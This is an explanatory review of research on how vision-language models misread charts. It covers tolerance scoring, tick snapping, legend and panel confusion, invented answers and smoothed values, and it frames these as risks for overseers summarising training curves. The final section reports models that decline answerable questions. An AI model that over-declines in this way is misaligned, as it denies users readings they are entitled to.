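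A percentage tolerance can also give odd results on volcano plots. In one question, the model must read the height of the point labelled Hk2, plotted as −log₁₀ of its false discovery rate, a measure of statistical significance. The reference answer is 46.86, so the 5% rule accepts answers up to 2.34 too high or too low. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 2.34 misstates the underlying rate by a factor of 10^2.34, or about 220. That error has no practical effect here, since nobody would act differently on rates of 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻⁴⁷.

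The reviewers found eight figures that disagreed with their deposited data. In one, the table implies a bar at 8.28, but the drawn bar ends at about 7.7. In another, the survival curves seem to have the wrong genotype labels. In all eight cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the figure rather than the table, so the model was reading what was drawn.

This suggests using reader models to look for such discrepancies, although most of their flags would be false alarms. Suppose someone ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,200 similar questions and flagged every reading that differed from the table by more than 5%. With an error rate of 12.5%, the model would raise about 150 false alarms. If the questions included eight real discrepancies, at best about one flag in twenty would be genuine. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for narrowing down what people should check.

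### Snapping to ticks

One PlotGround question is about a horizontal bar with a value of 4.99. The last label on the axis is 4, and the bar visibly extends past it. Eight of the sixteen models answered 4, an error of 20%, and only three answered 5. Two others answered 4.2 and 4.5, and the rest were further off, with answers ranging from 3 to 40.

Zhang and colleagues think that models locate a mark relative to the nearest tick and then report that tick, or a round number close to it. If so, a model will be very accurate on values near a label and much less accurate in between. The researchers found this pattern by inspecting wrong answers and don't report how often it occurs.

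Tests on measuring instruments provide better evidence of the habit, because reading a dial or ruler also means interpolating between ticks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu et al., 2025) introduces MeasureBench, a test with 1,272 real photographs and 1,170 generated images of instruments such as pressure gauges, rulers and clocks. The true readings are spread fairly smoothly, but the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, cluster at multiples of ten.

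Clocks gave the most extreme result. Advertisements usually show clocks at 10:10, so the researchers left out photographs with that time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model in the same family, still answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clocks, and GPT-5 did so for 20%.

Lin and colleagues then trained the smaller Qwen model on 3,900 generated instrument images with evenly spread readings. Afterward, the model answered "10:10" on 3% of real clocks, down from 24%, and its answers clustered less at multiples of ten. But its accuracy on real photographs rose only from 14.6% to 19.7%. The preference for familiar numbers was therefore probably a small part of the problem, and the model still had trouble locating the pointer.

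Snapping is a particular problem when comparing values. Suppose the engineer's accuracy axis had a label only every ten points, and this run ended at 63% and last week's at 58%. A model that snapped both readings would report 60% for each, and the summary would show no improvement.

### How two small models compute a value

Niu and colleagues studied the internals of InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to see where the values the models report come from. They generated 500 plain bar charts with invented words as labels, whole-number values and no gridlines. Each question asked for the exact value of one bar. Across 5,932 questions, Qwen was right 97.6% of the time and InternVL 97.3%.

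The researchers then made edited copies of the charts. When they moved the top of the bar by one tick, swapped two legend entries or swapped two category labels, each model got both the original and the copy right in about 95% of pairs. The models did worse when every number on the axis was doubled and the bars stayed as drawn, so that a bar at 20 on an axis up to 50 became a bar at 40 on an axis up to 100. Qwen got both versions right in 72% of these pairs, and InternVL in 85%.

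Some of this drop may occur because the answer still has to be exact even though each unit covers half as many pixels after the doubling. That can't explain why Qwen lost more than the other model, because Qwen received the charts at three times the width and height.

To trace the calculation, Niu and colleagues used activation patching, in which researchers copy some of a model's internal vectors from one run into another and observe how the answer changes. Say that chart A shows a bar at 20 and chart B is identical except that the bar is at 25. The researchers run the model on chart B, but replace the vectors for one region of the image with those from chart A. They score the effect as

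*R* = (*M*ₚ − *M*_B) / (*M*_A − *M*_B)

Here *M* is the log-probability the model assigns to "20" minus the log-probability it assigns to "25". *M*_A and *M*_B come from the unpatched runs on the two charts, and *M*ₚ comes from the patched run. An *R* of 0 means the patch did not change *M*, and an *R* of 1 means it brought *M* to its value for chart A.

Patching the strip around the bar's top, where the two charts differ, gave an average *R* of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL. Patching the part of the bar that both charts share gave 0.33 and 0.49, even though that part covered more than twice as many visual tokens. Most of the information about height is therefore near the top edge, with some spread through the rest of the bar.

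These patches were applied where the image vectors enter the language model. An experiment with sets of four charts suggests that the models have not yet determined the bar's value at that point. In one such set, the bar might be at 20 or, one tick higher, at 25. Doubling the axis numbers changes these values to 40 and 50. The researchers ran the model on the chart showing 20, but replaced the bar vectors with those from the chart showing 25 and the axis vectors with those from the chart showing 40. None of these three charts shows a bar at 50, yet InternVL gave the equivalent of 50 the highest probability among the four candidate answers in 99.6% of the sets, and Qwen did so in 90.8%.

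So the image vectors carry height and scale separately, and the language model can combine them into a new value. If the bar's vectors had already contained a finished number, new axis vectors should not have doubled it. Height and scale are less clearly separated in Qwen. Its success rate rose to 99.6% when both sets of vectors came from the chart that actually showed the combined value, so its vectors seem to depend partly on the rest of their original chart.

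A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen and 36 in InternVL. Niu and colleagues repeated the patches at each layer to see how far through the stack each region of the image mattered. The legend lost its influence early, while the bar and the axis kept theirs for longer. In the middle layers, the series name in the question had taken over part of the legend's role. When they restored the legend vectors and then reset the vectors for that name, the effect of the legend patch fell from 0.97 to 0.54 in Qwen and from 0.91 to 0.70 in InternVL. The models seem to identify which bar the question refers to before they finish working out its value.

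Only Qwen showed anything like measuring the bar's height first and applying the axis scale afterwards. In Qwen, the bar kept at least half of its initial effect until about 60% of the way through the layers, and the axis until about 80%. In InternVL, the two effects faded at nearly the same depth.

The tracing used only charts that both models read correctly in every version, so it shows how these two small models read a chart successfully, but not what goes wrong when they misread a doubled axis.

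In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), models reading scatter plots wrote out the coordinates of the points before calculating with them. LLaMA-3.2, an open model from Meta, got 91% of the coordinates right on the simplest plots but only 20% on plots with many points. InternVL3 was close to perfect even on crowded plots. Giving the models the true coordinates improved their final answers, so misread positions caused a good part of the errors.

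### Right answers from wrong readings

A model can misread a scale and still give the correct number. In one MeasureBench example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that each small line above 60 on a measuring cylinder stood for 2 mL and that the liquid reached the third line, which gave the correct answer of 66 mL. But the model had misjudged how the scale was divided, and a later mistake cancelled the error. For instance, if the lines were really 1 mL apart and the liquid reached the sixth, the correct reading would also be 66 mL. Lin and colleagues frequently saw errors cancel in this way, and point out that this inflates any score based only on final answers.

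A model can also get the right answer by guessing. For an ammeter that showed 20 amperes, GPT-5 reasoned at length about the small divisions and answered 26. The smaller GPT-5-Mini switched between 18, 20 and 22 before answering 20, and got full credit.

Even with this help, the best model on MeasureBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 30.2% on the real photographs. It named the right unit 96.2% of the time but the right value only 30.7%. It correctly read 80.2% of the digital displays, where the task is mostly to recognise printed digits, but only 31.5% of the dials and 21.9% of the instruments with a straight scale, such as rulers.

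These models are now more than a year old. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did better than two earlier Google models on tasks including instrument reading, though some models in the comparison could use image tools. Gauges are still hard for models to read. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 2,922 tasks from real industrial sites, and the best model got both the value and the unit right 25.7% of the time. Many of the models stated wrong readings with high confidence. Oblique camera angles, haze and glare caused many of the errors. Charts on a screen have none of these problems, so gauge scores are a poor guide to how often a model will misread a chart.

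Models sometimes reason correctly about a chart but misread a value. The model that answered 101.5 cm on the growth chart in *Chartography* followed the correct curve but misjudged its height. Its answer was about 0.5% off the paper's reference answer, so it would have counted as correct even under PlotGround's 2% rule. Other models in the test read a peak two gridlines too low or assigned a place to the neighbouring band of a contour map. *Chartography* suggests several possible causes, including using the wrong tick interval, treating a nonlinear scale as linear, and snapping to a nearby label.

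An overseer who has the chart can at least compare 101.5 with the curve, but often the misread value never appears in the report. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) distinguishes misreadings that a model states outright from those implied only by a later comparison or conclusion. The engineer's report could easily contain the second kind. "Levels off near 62%" gives one height, but concluding that a curve levels off requires at least one other, which the report leaves out.

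## Finding the right line, legend entry and panel

The engineer's accuracy panel shows this run's line ending at 62% and last week's ending at 60%. If the reader model gives 60% as the final held-out accuracy, it may have found this run's line and misjudged its height, or it may have read last week's line correctly.

A misjudged height is usually off by a small distance on the page, but picking the wrong line produces an error as large as the gap between the lines, which can be any size. The wrong number also appears on the chart, so an engineer who checks the figure will find a line that ends at 60% and may well stop there. In a comparison, mixing up the lines reverses the conclusion, and someone reading the summary would think this run did worse than last week's. A chart test with a 5% tolerance would miss the mistake too.

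### Sorting the errors

*Do MLLMs See What We See?* makes this distinction in a classification of 309 wrong answers. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart. They asked each question with the options in five different orders, and had the models explain their choices. They then sorted the errors into four groups:

| Group | What goes wrong |
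|---|---|
| Translation | The model misunderstands the task or a vague word such as "large" |
| Perception | It misinterprets a colour, misreads a value, or looks at the wrong mark |
| Reasoning | It compares values wrongly, or uses faulty or incomplete logic |
| Coherence | Its explanation contradicts its answer, or the order of the options changes the answer |

"Misreads values" here means that the model finds the right mark but reads the wrong number from it. Looking at the wrong bar, segment or point is a separate category, which the researchers call "attention misalignment". Misread values dominated Claude's errors on pie charts and stacked bars.

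The researchers had to infer the type of error from the model's explanation, and one answer can fit several types. In one example, Claude was asked how many Asian countries had slower internet than South Korea. It put South Korea at about 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten slower countries, including China and Vietnam, which it put at 16.8. It then answered 11. Removing China and Vietnam from its list gives the correct answer, 8, so Claude read the speeds accurately enough but compared them incorrectly.

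*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well models chose a mark and how well they read it. It tested 15 models on 251 questions about multi-panel scientific figures. GPT-6 Astra checked each explanation against a reference, scoring the reading at whichever mark the model had chosen. In one question about human and mouse cells, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly found the longest bar in the human group's plot, but the question required the mouse group. Under this scheme, the model gets credit for the reading but not for the choice.

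Every model made reading errors most often, but the better ones chose the wrong object nearly as often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the best model in the study, identified the right object in 85% of its responses and gave a correct reading in 80%. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and conditions to look for on 57 questions, without revealing the value, it read the requested value correctly on 13 more of them.

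A model can fail in either way and still give the correct final answer. Of Gemini's 190 correct answers, 16 (8%) came with an explicit factual error about the figure. For Molmo2-8B, the weakest model, the share was 57%. Each question had only four options, so a model could also pick the right one by chance.

### Choosing a panel

In *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy changes with the number of panels. They generated 200 figures, about 41% with more than one panel, containing line plots, histograms, scatter plots and contour plots. They asked several of the cheaper GPT, Claude and Gemini models more than 33,000 questions about the figures.

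The models counted panels fairly well. The smallest Gemini model stayed close to the true count, and the smallest GPT model tended to overcount slightly. Identifying the type of plot was harder. The smallest GPT and Claude models became markedly less accurate as panels were added, while Gemini and a larger GPT model with more reasoning stayed roughly level. The paper shows these trends as curves, so the size of the decline would have to be estimated from the chart.

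Models also made more mistakes transcribing vertical-axis labels than horizontal-axis ones, probably because the text is rotated. That could matter to the engineer, whose reward and accuracy panels look alike except for their vertical-axis labels.

When Evans and colleagues asked about a single panel, they told the model where it was, for example "second from the top, middle panel". None of their questions required combining values from several panels. In *Beyond Single Plots*, Efat, Song and Tavanapong (2026) never told the models which panel to use. Their test, PolyChartQA, has 2,694 questions about 534 multi-panel figures from computer science papers. One question requires finding the difference between two methods' scores, which are in different panels because they come from different datasets. The best of nine models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, correctly answered about 71% of the 519 human-written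 questions. Accuracy generally fell as the number of panels rose.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models the same 365 questions with two kinds of image. Each question needed only one chart, and the image showed either that chart alone or that chart combined with one or two others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were 27 to 37 percentage points less accurate with the combined image.

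Ambiguous questions may account for part of this drop. The researchers replaced phrases like "the first chart" in the original questions with "the chart", so when two charts in the combined image could both answer a question, nobody could know which one was meant. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might show a smaller drop.

In a sample of human-written PolyChartQA questions that every model got wrong, 21–26% of errors came from selecting the wrong line and 15–21% from using the wrong panel. Misread values made up 15–26%. If each error was counted once, choosing the wrong line or panel caused at least 36% of the errors, more than misreading did.

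More panels do not always make a question harder. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test on cell biology figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.5% on questions about single-panel figures and 55.7% on questions about multi-panel ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly eight points higher on the multi-panel figures. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of panel count, but it suggests that what a question requires matters more than the number of panels in the figure.

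CrossPanel supports the same conclusion. Some of its questions combine observations that a reader can look up independently. In others, a finding in one panel determines where to look in the next. For example, a reader might have to find the treatment group with the highest score at six months and then report that group's result at twelve. Every model did worse on the second type. In the larger of the test's two question sets, the difference was 4 to 13 points for 14 of the 15 models.

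### Matching a legend entry to its line

Once the model has found the right panel, it has to work out which line belongs to this run. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making several versions of each of 900 generated charts, changing the legend but not the data.

In one set of edits, the researchers reordered the legend entries, moved the legend or shrank its text, none of which should affect the answer. A second set changed what the chart means. Suppose the legend gives this run dark blue and last week's run light blue, and the question is where this run ended. Swapping the two names changes the correct answer from 62% to 60%, but a model that matches the newer run to the higher line without using the legend would still answer 62%. In a third set, the researchers hid some or all of the legend, and the model should decline to answer if the entry it needs is gone.

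The table covers four of the twelve models. The last two rows show how often a model stayed correct after an edit that should not change the answer, and how often it switched to the new correct answer when the mapping changed.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the legend | 91.1% | 86.2% | 79.8% | 76.8% |
| Matching an entry to its mark | 84.4% | 69.0% | 75.2% | 61.5% |
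| Extracting the value | 78.3% | 62.3% | 47.6% | 57.7% |
| Answer stays correct | 76.9% | 64.8% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| Answer changes correctly | 80.2% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 31.0% |

All four models read the legend better than they applied it. GPT-4.1 mini usually kept its answer when the legend moved, but it updated its answer less than a third of the time when the names in the legend swapped places. An ordinary test would measure only its accuracy on the questions, which was 64%.

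Zhang and colleagues also group related questions about a chart into chains, and count a chain as correct only if every answer in it is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83.8% of individual questions correctly but completed only 52.4% of chains. Much of this gap would be expected even if the answers were independent, since three answers that are each right 83.8% of the time would all be right 59% of the time, and four would all be right 49% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that correct answers hide failed steps, but the edited legends are better evidence of this because nothing else in the chart changes.

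A follow-up experiment found that one of the shortcuts is to answer with a series' position in the legend. Qwen3.5-27B had to say where a series ranked visually, for example by the height of its line's endpoint. The model was right 58% of the time when the legend listed the series in the same order. When the orders conflicted, it was right only 30% of the time, and 36% of its answers gave the legend position instead. Plotting scripts often list runs in the order someone added them, regardless of how well they did.

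The way a chart distinguishes its data series also matters. On line and radar charts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.86 on applying the legend when the lines differed in colour, 0.80 when they differed in marker shape and 0.76 when they differed in line style, such as solid or dashed. Using both colour and markers raised the score for reading the legend to 1.00, from 0.84 with colour alone, but the score for applying it was 0.83, no better than with colour alone. On bar, pie and area charts, the score was only 0.50 with textures (hatching and dots), compared with 0.80 with colour.

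Missing legend entries caused the most trouble. In the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 95% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3.5-27B declined 77%. In a follow-up, Qwen3.5-27B declined 2% of the time when only the legend entry it needed was hidden, and 18% when the whole legend was removed. How often it declines therefore seems to depend heavily on how the testers build the questions. If a screenshot cuts off the last line of the engineer's legend, a model like this will probably name a colour anyway.

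Training seems to improve matching. After the small model Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of its weakest skills, its score for matching entries to marks rose from 52.9% to 69.0%. Value extraction improved less, from 43.6% to 50.7%.

### Following a line

The legend identifies a line by its appearance, but the reader still has to keep track of that line across the panel. This is easy if the line has its own colour. If several lines are the same grey, or two blues are hard to tell apart, the reader has to follow the line's path.

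Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, tested this skill using wires that never cross or touch. They asked models to list the coloured dots along one wire in order. Gemini 3 Flash got the full list right 76.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. Between 40% and 54% of the errors were jumps to a neighbouring wire, where the model started on the correct wire, switched partway along and continued on the wrong one.

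The researchers then used a single spiral with eight dots and wound it more tightly while keeping its length the same. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people stayed at about 99%. Doubling the resolution didn't help much. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its accuracy on the tightest spiral to about 76%, though other models gained much less.

Measurements inside the small model Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that when other lines are nearby, the model still represents its current position on a line but has less information about where the line goes next. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the vectors for the image patch that contained the current dot. The classifiers could always recover that dot's colour, but their accuracy at predicting the next dot on the line fell from 57% with no other lines nearby to 37% with two. The model's own accuracy fell from 100%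 to 28%.

Models also have trouble following a line through a crossing. In *TraversalBench*, Petrova, Chen and Soljačić (2026) asked models to list, in order, the markers along a single path that could cross itself. Accuracy was fairly steady up to the first crossing, then dropped sharply at that crossing, where the models had to choose which way to continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed every marker correctly for 82.3% of paths, GPT-5.4 for 78.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 12.8%.

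These tests are harder than reading most line plots, because a training curve runs from left to right and never doubles back. A model reading a final value can also start at the right-hand edge and ignore the crossings. But to report when one run overtook another, it has to identify both lines correctly on each side of the crossing.

Song, Efat and Tavanapong (2026), in *Assessing Y-Axis Influence*, propose a way to measure such mix-ups when a model turns a chart into a table. They score the table twice, once ignoring which series each number belongs to and once taking the series names into account. The swapping error is the first score minus the second. Suppose this run was at 61% and last week's at 59% at step 4,000, and the model swaps the two values. Both values count as correct in the first comparison and as wrong in the second.

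In tests of older models such as GPT-4o, this confusion increased with the number of legend entries. Chart type made little difference, so crossing lines can't be the whole explanation.

### Thin and faint marks

A model can also overlook a mark. One task in *Chartography* uses a Sankey diagram, which draws flows as bands. Every model found the largest flow into one sector but missed the three thinner flows beside it, so all of them failed. The models had no tools for zooming in.

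An omitted mark is especially hard to notice in a summary, because every statement in the summary can still be true. For example, "The largest input to this sector is X" would be correct even if the model had left out three smaller inputs. To notice the omission, an overseer would need the diagram or some idea of how many inputs to expect.

Small marks are easy to miss in ordinary charts too. Evans and colleagues found that models counted histogram bars well when there were few, but increasingly undercounted as the number rose. Shrinking the image thins its lines, which can make small marks even easier to miss. If the engineer plots individual runs as faint lines behind a bold average, the one run that diverged may be barely visible in the image the model receives.

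## Invented answers and trends the data do not show

Reader models also give answers that the plotted data do not support. The engineer's six-panel figure could produce several such errors. If the engineer asks for held-out accuracy at step 12,000, the model might give a number even though the run stopped at step 10,000. If the accuracy line dips sharply and recovers, the model might describe steady improvement. If a colleague has titled the reward panel "Reward keeps climbing", the model might repeat the title even though the line has turned down.

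### Questions the chart cannot answer

In *CHARTHAL*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 1,062 questions about figures from CharXiv. Only 239 are ordinary questions answerable from the chart. Another 269 are about a subject unrelated to the chart, and 344 ask for a detail that would fit the chart but isn't in it, such as a year beyond the end of the axis. The remaining 210 start from a false statement. The engineer's figure shows reward rising throughout, so a question of this kind might be "Since reward fell after step 2,000, what was its lowest value?" Each group contains descriptive, reasoning and open-ended questions.

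OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the questions and reference answers, people corrected or discarded them, and GPT-4o scored each response as right or wrong. To pass on an unanswerable question, a model generally has to point out the problem, but if the question is open-ended, it may sometimes speculate as long as it makes the uncertainty clear. Models were given only the chart and the question, and were not told that some questions had no answer. The table shows pass rates for seven of the models at their default settings.

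| Model | Irrelevant | Missing detail | False premise | Answerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.1 | 69.8 | 19.0 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 58.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 23.0 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 67.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 36.9 | 6.7 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.2 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 79.9 | 27.0 |
| o4-mini | 11.5 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 8.6 |

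GPT-5-mini did best on answerable questions but handled only 8% to 16% of the questions in each of the other groups correctly. Questions with false premises were the hardest, and six of the nine open models handled none of them correctly. Most models did best on descriptive questions and worst on open-ended ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 60.3% on descriptive questions, 50.3% on reasoning questions and 36.7% on open-ended ones.

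Some of these failures are less serious than inventing an answer. By the written criteria, a model fails if it gives the right number but doesn't mention the false premise, or if it correctly answers an irrelevant question from general knowledge. The overall score is also a poor way to rank reader models. A program that replied "The chart does not show this" to every question would pass on nearly all the irrelevant and missing-detail questions. That is 613 of 1,062, or about 58%, a higher score than any model in the test.

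The newest models in the table are from 2025, and this year's LegendBench suggests progress since then, with GPT-5.6 Sol often declining to answer unanswerable questions. But Qwen3.5-27B, which also declined most of the unanswerable questions there, almost never did so when the researchers hid a single legend entry, so a model that does well on one kind of unanswerable question may not do well on another.

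The wording of the prompt can matter more than the model. The CharXiv and ChartQAPro prompts include an instruction that models may call a question unanswerable. Wang, Cui and colleagues ran CharXiv's unanswerable questions with and without that instruction. Without it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score fell from 76.0% to 1.4%, and the 7B version's fell from 56.6% to 18.0%. They conclude that the instruction distorts the measurement, but an engineer who writes the prompt can easily add it. The comparison doesn't show how many answerable questions the instructed models would have refused.

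Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the habit of answering anyway to how models are trained. During training, a model pays a penalty, the loss, for giving a low probability to the correct answer *A*. With the question *Q* and the image *V*, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty that remains about the answer. A model that ignores the image can get down to *H*(*A* | *Q*). The cost of ignoring it is therefore

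*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the training questions include "Does the loss fall over the run?" and the answer is yes 95% of the time. If the chart always settles the matter, ignoring it costs only about 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally common. In addition, ordinary training data pair each question with an image that answers it. The loss therefore never penalises what a model does with a blank image or the wrong one.

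### Smoothed lines and other invented values

A chart can contain the answer and the model can still report something that nobody drew. To look for this, researchers can have a model turn a whole chart into a table and compare it with the source data. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), models did this for 3,600 bar, line, scatter, pie and radar charts without printed values. They received each table with the headings in place and the numbers blanked out. The researchers measured error as

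error = average of |reported value − true value| / largest value in the chart

GPT-4o had an error of 13.4%, compared with 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.9% for GLM-4.5V, a large open model. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model for the task, which lowered its error from 16.0% to 4.9%.

Where a line had a sudden spike or drop, the models tended to repeat the same value or report a smoother trend. When a bar had zero height, they often copied or interpolated a value from its neighbours, and the values after it could also be wrong. They miscounted digits on axes with labels above about 100,000, misjudged pie slices larger than half the circle, and overestimated small values near the centre of radar charts. The paper illustrates these errors with example charts but does not count them. A practitioner who extracts data to model disease progression had independently noticed models repeating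 one value in several consecutive cells.

He and colleagues suspect that models expect smooth trends because of their training. Another possible cause is that a model writes a table one number at a time, so it can base each number partly on the ones before it. Errors did grow towards the end of the tables. Values filled in this way look reasonable on their own, as do values snapped to ticks.

Smoothing barely affects the average error, but it can remove the one fact the overseer needed. Suppose a line chart shows how often a deployed model refused dangerous requests on each of 40 days, and the rate was 95% on 39 days and 60% on one. A reader model that reports 95% for every day has an average error of (35/95)/40, or about 0.9%. The lowest average error on line charts in the study was 4.35%, so this reading would look excellent even though it missed the day the safeguard partly failed. A summary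 that says "refusals held steady at about 95%" would also be close to the true average of 94.1%. Smoothing can hide spikes in training curves in the same way.

A zero can also be the important value, for example if a filter caught none of the attacks in one category. A model that reported the neighbouring bar's value instead would make a complete failure look like an ordinary result. Errors in the number of digits are easier to catch, because an overseer usually knows whether a run had 100,000 steps or a million.

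### Printed labels

Printing the values on a chart makes these errors much rarer. In a pilot, He and colleagues drew 50 charts with and without these labels and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read both versions. Its average error was 1.3–1.8% of the true value with labels and 7.2–7.4% without. *ChartAgent* (2025) repeated the comparison on 300 questions from ChartBench. Without labels, accuracy dropped sharply for the general models and least for an agent that could use image tools.

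Gemini could hardly have come within about 7% on average without using the marks, so it would be wrong to conclude that models look only at the labels. Removing labels shows that a model reads marks less precisely than text, which is also true of people.

A more direct test is to label a chart with the wrong values. *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (2025) describes an early pilot in which models relied heavily on the printed values even when those values did not match the bars. Trusting the label is defensible, since printed numbers are usually right, but an overseer would want to be told about the mismatch.

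### Familiar answers, titles and accompanying text

The same researchers also tested whether models answer from general knowledge. They redrew the 12 charts of a standard chart-reading test for people, replacing the values so that every correct answer differed from the original. Early 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini then answered each of the 53 questions 120 times with the chart and 120 times without it. GPT-4 beat random guessing on only 25 questions and Gemini on 24, and the researchers could not confirm that seeing the chart helped.

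Newer models do much better, but they still have trouble when the data change. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 440 questions from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum, rebuilt their charts as code, then made ten versions of each chart with different data and recalculated the answers. As a control, they tested the rebuilt charts with the original data, and models generally did about as well on these as on the original charts.

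With new data, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the ChartMuseum questions fell from 70.4% to 55.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 69.0% to 54.1%. On CharXiv there was no reliable drop overall. The next table averages results from nine proprietary models, counting only the questions each model had answered correctly on the original chart.

| Source of the chart | Correct new answer | Old answer repeated | Different wrong answer |
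|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| CharXiv | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| ChartMuseum | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |

A model that repeats its old answer after a chart is altered may be answering from memory. One chart shows the ages at which people do various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasts longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "Watching TV" for the original chart, then gave the same answer for an altered version where it was wrong. Its explanation of the altered chart fitted the original better. More generally, when GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated an old answer, their explanations scored 86 to 89 out of 100 for reusing claims about the original chart, compared with 58 to 66 when they gave a different wrong answer.

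Still, repeated answers make up less than a quarter of the failures, and some must be coincidental. If a question has four possible answers and the correct one changes, a model that picks one of the three wrong answers at random will repeat the old answer a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate memorisation from random variation, misreading or harder charts. In one altered chart, for instance, the axis no longer labelled the month that was the answer, so models had to infer it.

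A chart's title can also influence how a model reads it. *The Plot Thickens* (Valentim, Dhanoa and colleagues, 2025) varied the chart types, colours and titles of the same standard test to produce 380 charts. The type of title significantly affected the accuracy of GPT-4o and a Gemini model, while the choice of colours did not. *Quick-View Takeaways* (2026) found that the length and message of a title also changed which pattern people identified in line charts from the news. An engineer who glances at a panel titled "Reward keeps climbing" might well miss a downturn.

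Text next to the chart can have a similar effect, especially when the chart is hard to read. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, paired 229 charts with short reports that supported a different answer. They blurred the chart in steps while leaving the report clean, then garbled the report while leaving the chart clean. For six open models, they measured the preference between the two answers as

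*m* = average log-probability per token of the report's answer − the same average for the chart's answer

In all six models, blurring the chart raised *m* by more than garbling the report lowered it. The answers of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern. The pattern persisted when a picture of a table replaced the chart, so it isn't specific to bars and lines. On arithmetic problems, where the picture contained one word problem and the text another, the pattern reversed in five of the six models.

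It is reasonable for a model to rely on the more legible source if it discloses this in its answer. The prompt in this experiment included a warning that the two sources conflicted. An engineer who pastes last week's notes next to a six-panel figure gives no such warning, and software then shrinks the figure, making it harder to read.

### Did the model look at the marks?

*Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026) removed the charts from 727 multiple-choice questions, and the average scores of seven models fell by only 10 to 26 percentage points. On one group of questions, InternVL3-8B scored higher without the chart (67.7%) than with it (56.3%). This shows that a model can get many of the answers from the question and the options alone, though the models may still have used the charts when they had them.

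A model's explanation is also weak evidence that it looked at the chart. In *MIRAGE* (2026), models described images they had never received, and the descriptions looked no different from those of real images. An overseer who reads "the blue line flattens after step 4,000" can't assume from that detail that the model saw the line.

The best evidence that models do use the marks comes from a test in which Niu and colleagues gave two small models bar charts with invented names, so that general knowledge could not help. The models usually followed a one-tick change in a bar, relying mostly on its top edge. An edit that did not affect the bar they were asked about changed whether their answer was correct in less than 1% of cases. These results show that the models can read marks when nothing else suggests an answer. They don't show whether the models still do so with a chart of training loss,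 which everyone expects to fall.

### Declining too often

A model that answers "this cannot be determined from the chart" avoids inventing an answer, but it may respond the same way to readable charts. *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (2025) reports an extreme case from a test on diagrams from scientific papers. The small model Phi-4-Multimodal got 93.3% of the unanswerable questions right, but only 14% to 32% in the four main groups of answerable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini got 33.8% of the unanswerable questions right and 85% to 88% in those four groups.

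Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, measured this trade-off in newer models. They took exam questions with images and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image. They then compared an ordinary prompt, a prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers, and a set-up in which a second agent checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of answerable questions each system got right, then the percentage of unanswerable questions it declined.

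| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.7 / 1.2 | 68.3 / 4.9 |
| Prompt with consequences | 59.7 / 41.7 | 61.8 / 37.2 |
| Same prompt and a checking agent | 36.3 / 90.1 | 57.1 / 64.0 |

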